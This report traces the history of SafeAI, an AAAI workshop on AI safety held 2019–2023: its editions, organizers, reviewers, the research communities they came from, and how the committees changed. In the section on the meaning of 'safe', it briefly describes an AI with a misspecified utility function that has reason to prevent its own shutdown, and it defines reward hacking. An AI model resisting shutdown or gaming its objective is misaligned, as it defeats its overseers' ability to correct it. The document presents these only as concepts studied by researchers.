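# The organizers and reviewers of SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

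## What SafeAI was and which research communities met there

SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, ran alongside the main yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Its five editions on record took place between January 2019 and February 2023. Researchers submitted papers, and those whose papers the reviewers accepted gave short talks, followed by a group debate. The workshop's home page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists its subjects as safety engineering for AI, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards. Engineers who work on the safety of cars and aircraft, machine learning researchers, and people who study threats to humanity's survival served on the same committees, though they meant different things by "safe".

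### The five editions

| Edition | Date | Place | Host conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 January 2019 | Honolulu, Hawaii | AAAI-19 |
| Second | 7 February 2020 | New York City | AAAI-20 |
| Third | 8 February 2021 | Online | AAAI-21 |
| Fourth | 28 February (half a day) and 1 March 2022 | Online | AAAI-22 |
| Fifth | 13–14 February 2023 | Washington DC | AAAI-23 |

The dates of the first three editions come from the organizers' own summary, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021). The date of the fourth comes from AAAI's report on its 2022 workshops (Aha, Alderucci and colleagues), and the date of the fifth comes from *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

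SafeAI's 2021 call for papers announced two days in "Virtual Vancouver", but the workshop lasted one day. The 2022 call still listed Vancouver as a physical venue, but AAAI then moved every session online, according to SafeAI's *Program* page for that year.

The name SafeAI also gets confused with AISafety, a separate workshop that the organizers called a "sister" event in SafeAI's call for 2020. The organizers themselves mixed up the two names at least once, in the 2023 summary, which has "the series of AISafety workshops" where the 2021 version had "SafeAI".

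SafeAI was small. AAAI limited most of its 2019 workshops to between 25 and 65 participants. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) records 33 submissions to the first SafeAI, and each later edition drew between 44 and 53.

### What each committee decided

AAAI leaves most of the work to the people who propose a workshop. In its call for proposals for 2023, AAAI asked them for a plan of about two pages covering the topic, the format, earlier workshops in the area, and the organizers' names and expertise. Once AAAI accepts a plan, the organizers write and distribute the call for papers, select the participants and arrange publication. AAAI provides rooms and sets the dates, and it can cancel a workshop if the organizers miss deadlines or attract too few people. The organizers therefore decide which subjects are on topic and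 whom to ask for reviews, and these choices probably shape a workshop more than anything that happens on the day.

In the same call, AAAI says it would ideally like three or four organizers who know the field, bring differing perspectives and have active connections to the communities they hope to attract. SafeAI's organizers certainly had differing perspectives, but there were usually more of them than AAAI's ideal, with committees of four to nine members. In its call for the 2027 conference, AAAI discourages teams of more than five unless they have strong reasons, a condition absent from the 2023 call.

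SafeAI first listed a separate steering committee in 2023. Its four members were earlier SafeAI organizers, and SafeAI's *Committees* page names them without describing their duties. A steering committee usually advises from a distance and keeps a series going from year to year. The usual division of work may resemble that at Cloud Intelligence, a 2020 AAAI workshop on running cloud services. In a report reproduced in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash, et al., 2020), its program chair thanked the program committee for evaluating papers and the steering committee for its support in launching the event. Organizing and steering seem less separate at SafeAI, since all four steering members co-authored the 2023 summary with the four organizers.

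The program committee judged the submissions. The organizers invited experts to serve on it, and in 2021 they also listed themselves as members. Authors uploaded manuscripts to EasyChair, a website that conferences use to handle submissions, and two or three committee members reviewed each one. The organizers promised that number in SafeAI's first call for papers, and the summaries of the 2021 and 2023 editions report at least two reviewers per paper. Based on the reviews, the committee accepted each submission as a full paper, a talk or a poster, or rejected it.

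Review at SafeAI was single-blind, meaning that reviewers knew who had written a paper but stayed anonymous themselves. This lets reviewers criticize freely, but an author's reputation can influence the verdict. Some AAAI workshops, including a 2019 workshop on emotion in text, required double-blind review, which also hides authors' names from reviewers. SafeAI made this optional by accepting anonymized manuscripts.

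Reviewers had a light workload and a short schedule. In 2021, 44 submissions needed at least 88 reviews from a committee of just over fifty people. For the 2020 edition, submissions were due on 20 November 2019 and decisions on 8 December, 18 days later. Accepted papers went to CEUR-WS, a free online service for workshop proceedings that does not remove papers after publication. According to the 2023 call in AAAI's workshop program, authors who did not want a permanent publication could opt out.

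With only two or three readers per paper, it mattered a good deal which field those readers came from.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond call safety in AI "a nebulous concept" in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a university white paper that makes defining it the field's first task. Participants at SafeAI used three working definitions of safety, each with its own criterion for success.

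Safety-critical systems engineers consider a system safe when evidence has shown that the risk of harm in a stated use is acceptably low. They usually show this with an assurance case, a structured argument that runs from a broad claim down to test results.

For a driverless car, the top claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians well enough to carry passengers on certain city streets in daylight. This depends on narrower claims: the cameras detect a person at a required distance, the training images include children and wheelchair users, and a backup system brakes when the main one has low confidence in its output. Each of these needs support from road tests, simulations or records of past failures. A critic can then challenge a single step in the argument. If nobody tested the cameras in fog, the engineers must either test them or withdraw the claim for foggy days.

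Machine learning makes such arguments harder to build because no programmer wrote the rule the network uses to recognize a pedestrian, so an inspector cannot check it line by line. Researchers at York have worked on reusable templates for this situation, and Colin Paterson presented some of them at the 2020 edition, according to the University of York's page *SafeAI 2020 AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

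Machine learning researchers treat safety largely as a property of the trained model. They want the model to be robust, meaning that it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because someone has tampered with them.

The standard problem is the adversarial example. As Barash and colleagues explain in their report on a neighbouring workshop, an attacker adds changes too small for a person to notice, and the classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives the wrong label. The idea has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a classifier *f* labels an image *x* correctly. It is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

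*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ of size at most ε.

A defender has to rule out every δ that breaks the equation, because an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also act earlier, by adding mislabelled examples to the training data.

The formula has no term for the road or the passengers, so a classifier can satisfy it and still steer a dangerous car, such as one with bad brakes. A classifier can also fail the test without causing harm if a second sensor catches the error. A robustness result is one piece of evidence in an assurance case, which needs much more. Safety engineers and machine learning researchers are most likely to misunderstand each other on this point.

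**Existential-risk researchers** study advanced systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Such a system would be safe if it pursued goals that people endorse and if people could still correct it or switch it off. Robustness alone does not help much, because a system that pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous if it perceives the world accurately.

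A system can have the wrong goal without any malfunction. Designers often express a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the system picks the action with the highest expected score. If they score a system only on a factory's output, it will pollute the river next to the factory whenever that raises output even slightly. It also has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would lower the score. Peter Eckersley's invited talk at the 2019 workshop addressed these problems. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the talk in *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* under a title that includes the phrase "why your AGI should not have a utility function".

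SafeAI's first call for papers covered all these concerns in one list of eighteen topics. The list included safety standards and certification as well as reward hacking, in which a system earns its score through a trick its designers did not intend. The groups' concerns overlap in practice. For example, a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign is a problem for both machine learning researchers and safety engineers. The committees also included people who work mainly on ethics or policy and fit none of the three groups well.

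### The institutions on the lists

SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* page lists an arms manufacturer and a campaigning nonprofit on adjacent lines. Six institutions come up often enough that a newcomer will need an introduction to them.

CEA LIST is a French public research institute for digital systems, near Paris. It belongs to the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, abbreviated CEA in French. It is easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism, because writing about AI risk often uses CEA for that charity and SafeAI's lists include existential-risk organizations. The charity supports the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk from AI. The organizers' opening slides for 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), and their *Proceedings of the Workshop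 on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) both spell out CEA as the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique.

The representative of Lockheed Martin, an American aerospace and defence company, came from Advanced Technology Laboratories, a research division of the company, according to the title page of Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*.

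The University of York, in England, has a long-standing group of researchers on assurance and safety-critical software. Gleirscher (2018), in *CfP*, forwarded SafeAI's first call for papers to a mailing list on system safety in October 2018, signing as a visiting researcher in York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group. Safety engineers could therefore hear of the workshop without following AI conferences.

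The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. The committee lists show only "University of Cambridge", but CSER wrote on its news page, *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), that it co-organised the first edition. Its stated reasons were that such workshops embed safety in the wider field of AI and give good safety research a place to publish.

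The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, including advanced AI, and funds research on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The group works on AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from them, one proposed remedy for the wrong-goal problem.

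### Sorting people into communities

To count how many people came from each community, this report first classifies them by listed affiliation, the employer or institution beside each name, because every committee list includes it and any reader can check it. Affiliation is enough when the institution has a single clear purpose, as FLI does. It is much less informative for a university or a large company. Russell is listed under "UC Berkeley", where thousands of people have no connection to his center, and someone listed under "University of Cambridge" could be a historian. In such cases, this report classifies people by their published work.

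José Hernández-Orallo, one of the organizers, shows why a person may need two labels. His listed affiliation, the Universitat Politècnica de València, is a Spanish technical university, which suggests only that he is some kind of AI researcher. In 2021 he and two co-authors, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, presented a poster at SafeAI on negative side effects. These are the damage a system does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it to avoid that damage. Their experiments used SafeLife, a simple simulated world in which a software agent has to finish a task without wrecking unrelated patterns.

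The poster uses ordinary machine-learning methods, running agents in a test environment and measuring what they do. It studies a small version of the wrong-goal problem, with grid cells in place of the river in the factory example. Hernández-Orallo counts in both communities because this topic is central to existential-risk research, although one poster is slim evidence and writing with a colleague from Cambridge does not by itself make someone an existential-risk researcher. Because some people count in both communities, the community totals can add up to more than the number of people on a list.

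## Who organized the workshop, 2019 to 2023

Ten people organized SafeAI over its five editions. Only Xiaowei Huang, of the University of Liverpool, organized all five. José Hernández-Orallo and Mauricio Castillo-Effen organized the first four and moved to the steering committee for the fifth.

| Name | Listed affiliation | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA LIST; ECSEL JU in 2022 | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer | – |
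| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer | – |
| Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer | steering |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer | steering |
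| Xin Cynthia Chen | University of Hong Kong; ETH Zurich in 2023 | – | organizer | organizer | organizer | organizer |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute | – | organizer | organizer | organizer | steering |
| John McDermid | University of York | – | organizer | organizer | organizer | steering |
| Gabriel Pedroza | CEA LIST | – | – | – | organizer | organizer |
| Andreas Theodorou | Umeå University | – | – | – | – | organizer |
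| **Number of organizers** | | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The names come from the proceedings of each edition, beginning with SafeAI's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), and from SafeAI's committee page for 2023. A dash means the person was neither an organizer nor a steering member that year.

The number of organizers fell from nine to four in 2023, mostly because four of them moved to the steering committee. Espinoza and Ó hÉigeartaigh left, and Theodorou, who had reviewed papers for the 2020 edition, joined. All eight members of the organizing and steering committees edited SafeAI's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023* (2023).

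The order of names is a poor guide to who did the work. In 2021, SafeAI's committee page and its *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (2021) list the same eight people in different orders. Only Espinoza has the same place in both, at the top, so the top place probably went to the lead organizer. The only other job on record is submitting the proceedings to CEUR-WS, which Hernández-Orallo did for the first two volumes and Chen did for the next three.

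Only Castillo-Effen and Mallah had American affiliations, although three of the five editions took place in the United States. No organizer was affiliated with a company that builds the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### What the organizers worked on

Four of the ten were safety-critical systems engineers. McDermid, a professor of software engineering, led York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studies how to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. Espinoza had worked on safety certification before he came to CEA LIST. Pedroza and colleagues' summary lists a paper that Pedroza co-wrote for the 2023 edition, on combining several criteria into one assessment of an AI system's trustworthiness. Castillo-Effen worked for an aerospace company, which has to show that its aircraft are safe to fly. This is weaker evidence of being a safety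 engineer, since such a company's research laboratory may also employ machine learning researchers.

Huang is a machine learning researcher who works on verifying neural networks, which means proving that a classifier is robust instead of only testing it on some altered inputs. This work is close to safety engineering because safety engineers can use such proofs.

Chen's background is the hardest to determine. For 2023, the committee page lists Chen at ETH Zurich, but the proceedings still list a university in Hong Kong. Chen's field is most likely machine learning, since the email address given in a 2024 workshop summary belongs to ETH's computer science department.

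Ó hÉigeartaigh helped lead CSER, and Mallah ran AI projects at FLI, so both count as existential-risk researchers. Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure what AI systems can do, counts as both a machine learning researcher and an existential-risk researcher. The evidence for the existential-risk label is a little stronger than one poster, because when CSER announced that it had sponsored a related workshop in 2019, it named only him and Ó hÉigeartaigh among the eight organizers.

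Theodorou worked on the transparency and accountability of AI systems and fits none of the three communities.

| Community | 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | 2022 | 2023 organizers | 2023 steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical systems engineering | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Existential risk | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hernández-Orallo appears twice in each column except that for the 2023 organizers.

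The communities had equal numbers of organizers for the first three editions, and the three people who joined in 2020 included one from each community. This may be a coincidence, and the numbers would no longer be equal if Chen were moved to another row.

The change in 2023 matters more because none of the four people who ran that edition was an existential-risk researcher. Researchers from that community remained only on the steering committee. The 2023 call for papers lists the same eighteen topics as the 2019 call, including the safety of AGI, so it shows no sign that the change narrowed the workshop.

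### A new lead organizer and two departures

Espinoza was listed first among the organizers of the first three editions. SafeAI's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (2022) lists Pedroza first, and Pedroza was first again in 2023. The lead therefore stayed at CEA LIST.

Espinoza was still at CEA LIST for the February 2021 edition, but by that summer he was working for ECSEL JU, a partnership between the European Union, national governments and industry that funds research on electronics. Later lists give his employer as KDT JU and then Chips JU, which are new names for the same partnership. He remained an organizer in 2022 and joined the reviewers in 2023. The timing suggests the new job had something to do with the handover, but the workshop's pages do not give a reason.

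Ó hÉigeartaigh was still an organizer of the fourth edition, in February and March 2022. He does not appear in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (2022) of AISafety, the sister workshop held that July, or among the organizers and steering members of SafeAI 2023. He seems to have left both workshops at about the same time, which makes a disagreement specific to SafeAI less likely, though the lists include no reason for his departure. After he left, Mallah was the only organizer or steering member listed with an existential-risk organization.

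### The same team at IJCAI

Mostly the same people ran SafeAI and its sister workshop, AISafety, which accompanies the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), another large general AI conference. AISafety usually meets in summer, while SafeAI met in winter.

The first AISafety took place in Macao in August 2019, about half a year after the first SafeAI. Its *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists eight organizers, including all of the first SafeAI's organizers except Castillo-Effen. The other four were Chen, Mallah, Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Freddy Lecue of Thales, a French defence and electronics company. Chen and Mallah helped organize the next SafeAI, but Yu and Lecue never organized one.

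From then on the two committees had almost the same members. AISafety's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (2020) has the same eight editors as SafeAI's volumes for 2020 and 2021. Pedroza joined them in AISafety's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (2021), listed last of nine. The same nine people then organized SafeAI 2022, with Pedroza listed first.

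Five people joined SafeAI's organizers after 2019. Three of them (Chen, Mallah and Pedroza) had already organized its sister workshop, AISafety, while McDermid and Theodorou had not. Organizing AISafety seems to have helped people become SafeAI organizers. Because of this overlap, the two workshops are not separate evidence that engineers and existential-risk researchers were coming together, since the same group was doing so twice a year.

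### The AI Safety Landscape

At AISafety in 2019 the organizers also began a project to map the field, called the AI Safety Landscape. They explained its purpose in a slide presentation, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), *AI Safety Landscape*. They argued that AI safety was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering and that people in the field needed more agreement on what their terms meant. They planned a series of workshop reports on the needs, current practices and gaps in each subfield of AI safety. The reports might eventually become a "body of knowledge", a reference work on what people in a profession should know.

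Espinoza and colleagues wanted to coordinate with three of the existing partial maps of the field. FLI, an existential-risk organization, had mapped safety research. Safety engineers at York's Assuring Autonomy programme were compiling a body of knowledge. DeepMind, a machine learning laboratory, had divided the field into specification (stating correctly what a system should do), robustness and assurance. Two of the three institutions had someone on SafeAI's committee, Mallah from FLI and McDermid from York.

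The call for papers for SafeAI 2020 invited position papers of two to four pages for the Landscape. On 6 February 2020, the day before the workshop, participants met at Bloomberg's offices to discuss what the Landscape should contain.

They considered whether AGI belonged on it. One argument for including it was that some AGI safety problems, such as the wrong-goal problem (labeled "value alignment" in the slides), have counterparts in present systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would not appear until much more powerful systems existed. Engineers and regulators might have little use for those problems in the near term. The slides do not record a decision or who took which side.

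The arguments depend on who would use the map. An engineer certifying a train next year can ignore a problem that only future systems will have, but a researcher trying to solve that problem in advance cannot. The participants' plan for the final product would have reduced this conflict but not resolved it. They imagined an interactive tool with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public, so that each group could see the part relevant to them.

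Participants also pointed out that the draft categories left out policy and governance, and some wanted ethics to have its own category. They thought the social sciences should play an important part. They also questioned whether the usual methods of safety engineering could assess systems with so many "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has thought to look for. This was a more basic challenge to the engineers than the argument about AGI, because an assurance case depends on someone having identified the hazards.

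People from more than a dozen organizations promised to contribute, and the group planned to publish a specification within a couple of months. AISafety's 2020 program included a session on the Landscape. The project probably led to the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), a directory entry, describes an online, interactive knowledge base built by consensus, which is very close to what the participants had planned. The entry does not mention the workshops, so the only evidence for the connection is the name and the similar aims.

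### After the fifth edition

SafeAI did not return in 2024 or 2025. It is not in AAAI's 2024 workshop program or among the 49 workshops listed in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues. Other organizers covered parts of its subject in 2025, with workshops on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, on AI governance, and on preparing for a world with superintelligence.

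It is less clear whether the series is over for good. The latest dates on SafeAI's home page are from the 2023 edition, but that does not rule out a revival in 2026 or 2027. AAAI will hold its next workshops on 22 and 23 February 2027. According to AAAI's call, that conference also has a special track on AI alignment, so alignment researchers now have a place in the main program as well.

Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology and others organized a 2025 workshop, also called SafeAI, alongside the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, according to the workshop's *Call for papers*. It was not a sixth edition of the AAAI workshop.

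The original organizers put their effort into AISafety. In August 2023 they held it jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, which means training systems by trial and error without letting them do harm while they learn. AISafety-SafeRL's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023) has fourteen editors, including all eight of SafeAI's organizers and steering members from that year. Espinoza was also on AISafety's steering committee, so he was still helping to run the workshops after he moved to SafeAI's reviewers.

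The 2024 AISafety workshop, in Jeju, South Korea, was much smaller than the last SafeAI. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions, of which the reviewers accepted eight. SafeAI had received 48 the year before. The organizers had added a question about safeguarding generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two of the eight papers dealt with text that such models produce or process.

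Pedroza had moved to ANSYS, which makes engineering simulation software, but remained the first-listed organizer. CEA LIST still had a representative, Fabio Arnez. Mallah was still at FLI in 2024 and later joined the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

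## Who reviewed the papers and how the list changed

SafeAI's website listed 47 program committee members for the 2020 edition, 41 for 2021, 49 for 2022 and 53 for 2023, not counting the organizers. These lists name 77 different people, 25 of whom are on all four.

No list of the 2019 reviewers has turned up. AAAI's workshop page and SafeAI's first call for papers both referred readers to the workshop's original website for the names. The front matter of the 2019 proceedings may also include them. Barash and colleagues named that year's speakers in their report but none of the reviewers.

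### Turnover from year to year

In this table, a person stays if the same name is on both lists, even if the affiliation has changed.

| Lists compared | On the earlier list | Stayed | Retention | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | 47 | 37 | 79% | 4 |
| 2021 to 2022 | 41 | 26 | 63% | 23 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 49 | 49 | 100% | 4 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 47 | 26 | 55% | 27 |

Most of the change came in 2022, when 15 people left SafeAI's list and 23 joined. All of the 23 were new except Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had been on the 2020 list but not the 2021 one.

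Pedroza also replaced Espinoza as first-listed organizer in 2022. Two of that year's new reviewers, Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Agnes Delaborde of LNE, France's national testing laboratory, both co-wrote a paper with Pedroza for the 2023 edition. But Mattioli had already given an invited talk in 2021, when Espinoza was still listed first, and all eight earlier organizers were still on the committee in 2022, so any of them could have suggested new reviewers. The number of reviewers from CEA LIST fell from three to two, so Pedroza did not fill the list with close colleagues.

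Everyone on the old list stayed on in 2023, and the organizers may have just carried it over. They did at least go through it, because SafeAI's 2023 page gives new employers for Philippa Ryan Conmy, Mario Gleirscher and Chris Allsopp.

Some people who left the list later took part in the workshop in other roles. Theodorou came back as an organizer. Mark Nitzberg and François Terrier left the list in 2022, but Nitzberg was on a panel the next year and Terrier co-wrote a paper.

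### Two lists for 2021

The website and the proceedings list different reviewers for 2021. In the proceedings, Espinoza and colleagues thank 55 committee members: the 47 reviewers from 2020, in the same order, followed by the eight organizers. They also thank three "additional reviewers", a term that usually means people whom committee members asked for help.

The reviewer list on SafeAI's website leaves out the organizers and ten of the 47 reviewers. It adds Rob Alexander of the University of York, Simon Fuerst of BMW, Javier Garcia of the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind.

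The website's list is probably more accurate. It gives new employers for three reviewers, while the proceedings repeat their 2020 affiliations. The 2022 list also looks like a revision of the website's list, since it includes Fuerst and only one of the ten people the website had dropped. The organizers seem to have reused the previous year's acknowledgments in the proceedings, which they published before settling on a keynote speaker.

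The choice of list affects several results:

- **Retention.** According to the proceedings, none of the 2020 reviewers left in 2021, and 21 of the 47 left in 2022. Retention would then be 100% followed by 55%, instead of 79% followed by 63%.
- **Workload.** The minimum of 88 reviews works out at about 2.1 per person on the website's list and 1.6 per person if the organizers and everyone else in the proceedings took a share.
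- **DeepMind's reviewer.** The website has Kumar, while the proceedings still have Victoria Krakovna, who was on the 2020 list.

Both versions put the largest change in 2022. The counts below use the website.

### Who employed the reviewers

| Listed affiliation | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 (34%) | 18 (34%) |
| Public research, testing and government bodies | 8 (17%) | 15 (28%) |
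| Universities | 22 (47%) | 20 (38%) |
| Other nonprofits | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Two of the classifications are debatable. Rossi is listed under "IBM and University of Padova" and counts here under companies. Gopal Sarma is listed under the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center that counts here as a university because of its ties to MIT and Harvard. Reclassifying either would change any total by at most one.

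Few of the companies were AI laboratories. In 2020 they included the carmaker Renault, the car-parts maker DENSO, the Airbus subsidiary Apsys, and the chipmakers Intel and NVIDIA. The list also included small consultancies such as Adelard, which helps clients write assurance cases. Google DeepMind was the only company on the list building the most advanced AI models, and it had no reviewer after 2021. By 2023 BMW, Audi and the parts maker Valeo had joined Renault and DENSO, and Thales and Huawei each had two reviewers.

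The number of reviewers from public bodies nearly doubled between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 most came from French institutions, with three from CEA LIST and two from LAAS-CNRS, a robotics and computing laboratory in Toulouse. Rob Ashmore came from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The 2023 list adds reviewers from NASA's Ames Research Center, the German Aerospace Center, and TNO, a Dutch applied research organization. It also has three people from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, up from one.

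This growth came from recruitment. Of the 27 people on the 2023 list who were not on the 2020 list, 11 worked for public bodies, nine for companies and seven for universities. Reviewers from the three groups left at fairly similar rates. The universities also gained Ryan Conmy, who had moved from Adelard to York.

The university reviewers were the most varied group. In 2020 they included Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who works on the safety of driverless cars; Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who works on verification; and Heather Roff of Johns Hopkins, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons.

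The committee also became more European. The number of reviewers based in France or Germany rose from 13 of 47 to 23 of 53, while the number based in the United States fell from 14 to 11. These figures rely on the countries printed in the lists, which contain at least one mistake. The 2020 list places Sweden's Umeå University in the UK.

### Where the reviewers came from

Thirteen of the 47 reviewers on the 2020 list are also in the 2019 workshop program, which CSER published on its website. Ten were authors: Ashmore, Koopman, Sarma, Nathalie Baracaldo, Vahid Behzadan, Peter Flach, Brent Harrison, Stefan Kugele, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Roman Yampolskiy. The other three, Rossi, Lomuscio and Peter Eckersley, gave keynotes or invited talks.

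The organizers probably met some of these people through the first edition and then asked them to review, though some may already have been reviewers when they submitted a paper in 2019.

The evidence is better for later years, when both lists are available. Colin Paterson presented in 2020 and joined the reviewers in 2022. John Burden presented a poster in 2021 and also joined in 2022. Bowei Xi is the first author of the opening paper in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* and became a reviewer in 2023. Gleirscher, who had forwarded the first call for papers, is on every list from 2020 onward.

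Six of the 2023 reviewers also wrote or co-wrote five of the 28 papers accepted that year, according to the program in Pedroza and colleagues' summary. This is common in a small field, and conferences normally don't let reviewers assess their own papers. But review was single-blind, so whoever assessed those five papers could see that a fellow committee member had helped write them.

### How many were existential-risk researchers

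Nitzberg is the only 2020 reviewer whose listed affiliation is enough to identify him as an existential-risk researcher, because the list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI by name. Five others count because of their work:

- **Stuart Russell** is the center's founder.
- **Victoria Krakovna** co-founded FLI and worked on AI alignment at DeepMind. She had a paper on side effects at the sister workshop, in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*.
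- **Roman Yampolskiy**, of the University of Louisville, writes about whether people could control an AI much more intelligent than they are.
- **Gopal Sarma** co-wrote a paper for the 2019 session on AGI safety, which nobody would guess from his biomedical affiliation.
- **Brian Tse** works on AI governance. He is listed as "Affiliate at University of Oxford, China" and is the only person from Oxford on any of the four lists. His connection was probably to the Future of Humanity Institute, an existential-risk center that Oxford closed in 2024.

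Krakovna left the list in 2021, and Kumar, who worked on preventing AI systems from tampering with their own rewards, joined it. Nitzberg, Sarma and Kumar left in 2022, and Burden joined. Burden counts for the same reason as Hernández-Orallo, his co-author on the side-effects poster. The poster is slightly stronger evidence for Burden because he was also at Cambridge.

Four more people are borderline. Saisubramanian studies how to avoid negative side effects, and Harrison co-wrote a 2019 paper on safely interrupting an autonomous system. Rossi had a paper on value alignment at the sister workshop. Eckersley spoke about value alignment in 2019 and co-wrote the paper that introduced SafeLife. The bibliography site researchr lists that paper in the 2020 proceedings.

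All four worked on some form of the wrong-goal problem. The main count leaves them out because it also requires a link to an existential-risk organization or to work on much more advanced AI. A researcher can want to stop a household robot from knocking over a vase, which is an example of the wrong-goal problem, without having any view about human extinction. Anyone who thinks the topic is enough would count all four.

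| Rule | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: without Sarma, Tse and Burden, who have the least evidence | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Main count | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Broad: main count plus the borderline cases | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| *All reviewers* | *47* | *41* | *49* | *53* |

The number falls under every rule. In the main count, existential-risk researchers went from 13% of the committee in 2020 to 8% in 2023.

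Three of the community's six reviewers from 2020 were still on the list in 2023, close to the 55% retention rate for the whole list. Their number fell because the organizers recruited hardly any more of them. Of the 27 people on the 2023 list who had joined after 2020, only Burden came from that community.

Existential-risk researchers were always much scarcer among the reviewers than among the early organizers. In 2020 they were three of the eight organizers but only six of the 47 reviewers. Suppose the organizers had given each paper two reviewers at random. The chance that at least one was an existential-risk researcher would have been

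1 − (41/47 × 40/46) ≈ 24%.

The same calculation for 2023 gives about 15%. Organizers try to match papers to reviewers who know the subject, so the chance was probably higher for a paper on AGI and lower for one on car sensors. Still, most papers probably reached the workshop without anyone from this community reading them first.

### How much the famous names reviewed

If we count names, we assume that the people on the list did the work, and the best-known of them may have done very little. Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, comes first on the lists for 2020, 2021 and 2022, and second in 2023 after Espinoza. Raja Chatila, Rossi and Yampolskiy are also near the top whenever they appear. The order is not alphabetical, so the organizers probably put these names where potential authors would see them.

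The committee could easily have managed without a few of its members. The 48 submissions in 2023 needed at least 96 reviews, or fewer than two per person. If Russell and nine others had reviewed nothing, the other 43 members would have had a little over two reviews each. Bang and colleagues report a similar load for 2020, with 45 submissions for 47 reviewers.

The acknowledgments do not establish who reviewed the papers. In 2021 the organizers thanked all 55 people in the proceedings "for reviewing the submissions", including the ten whom the website had dropped. SafeAI did not publish the number of reviews each person wrote.

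Russell took part in other ways in 2023, when he co-wrote a paper for the workshop and spoke on a panel. If he and the other well-known existential-risk researchers reviewed little, their community had even less influence on which papers were accepted than one would infer from the counts. Busy engineers at Renault or NVIDIA may also have reviewed little, but the list had many more engineers who could take over the work.

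## What the programs show about the workshop's character

The organizers wanted the mix of people to connect different approaches to AI safety. In the first call for papers, they asked authors to bridge short-term and long-term issues, idealistic and pragmatic solutions, operations and policy, and industry and academia. They kept nearly the same list for later editions. The 2022 call leans slightly more towards engineering, describing the main interest as "a new perspective of system engineering".

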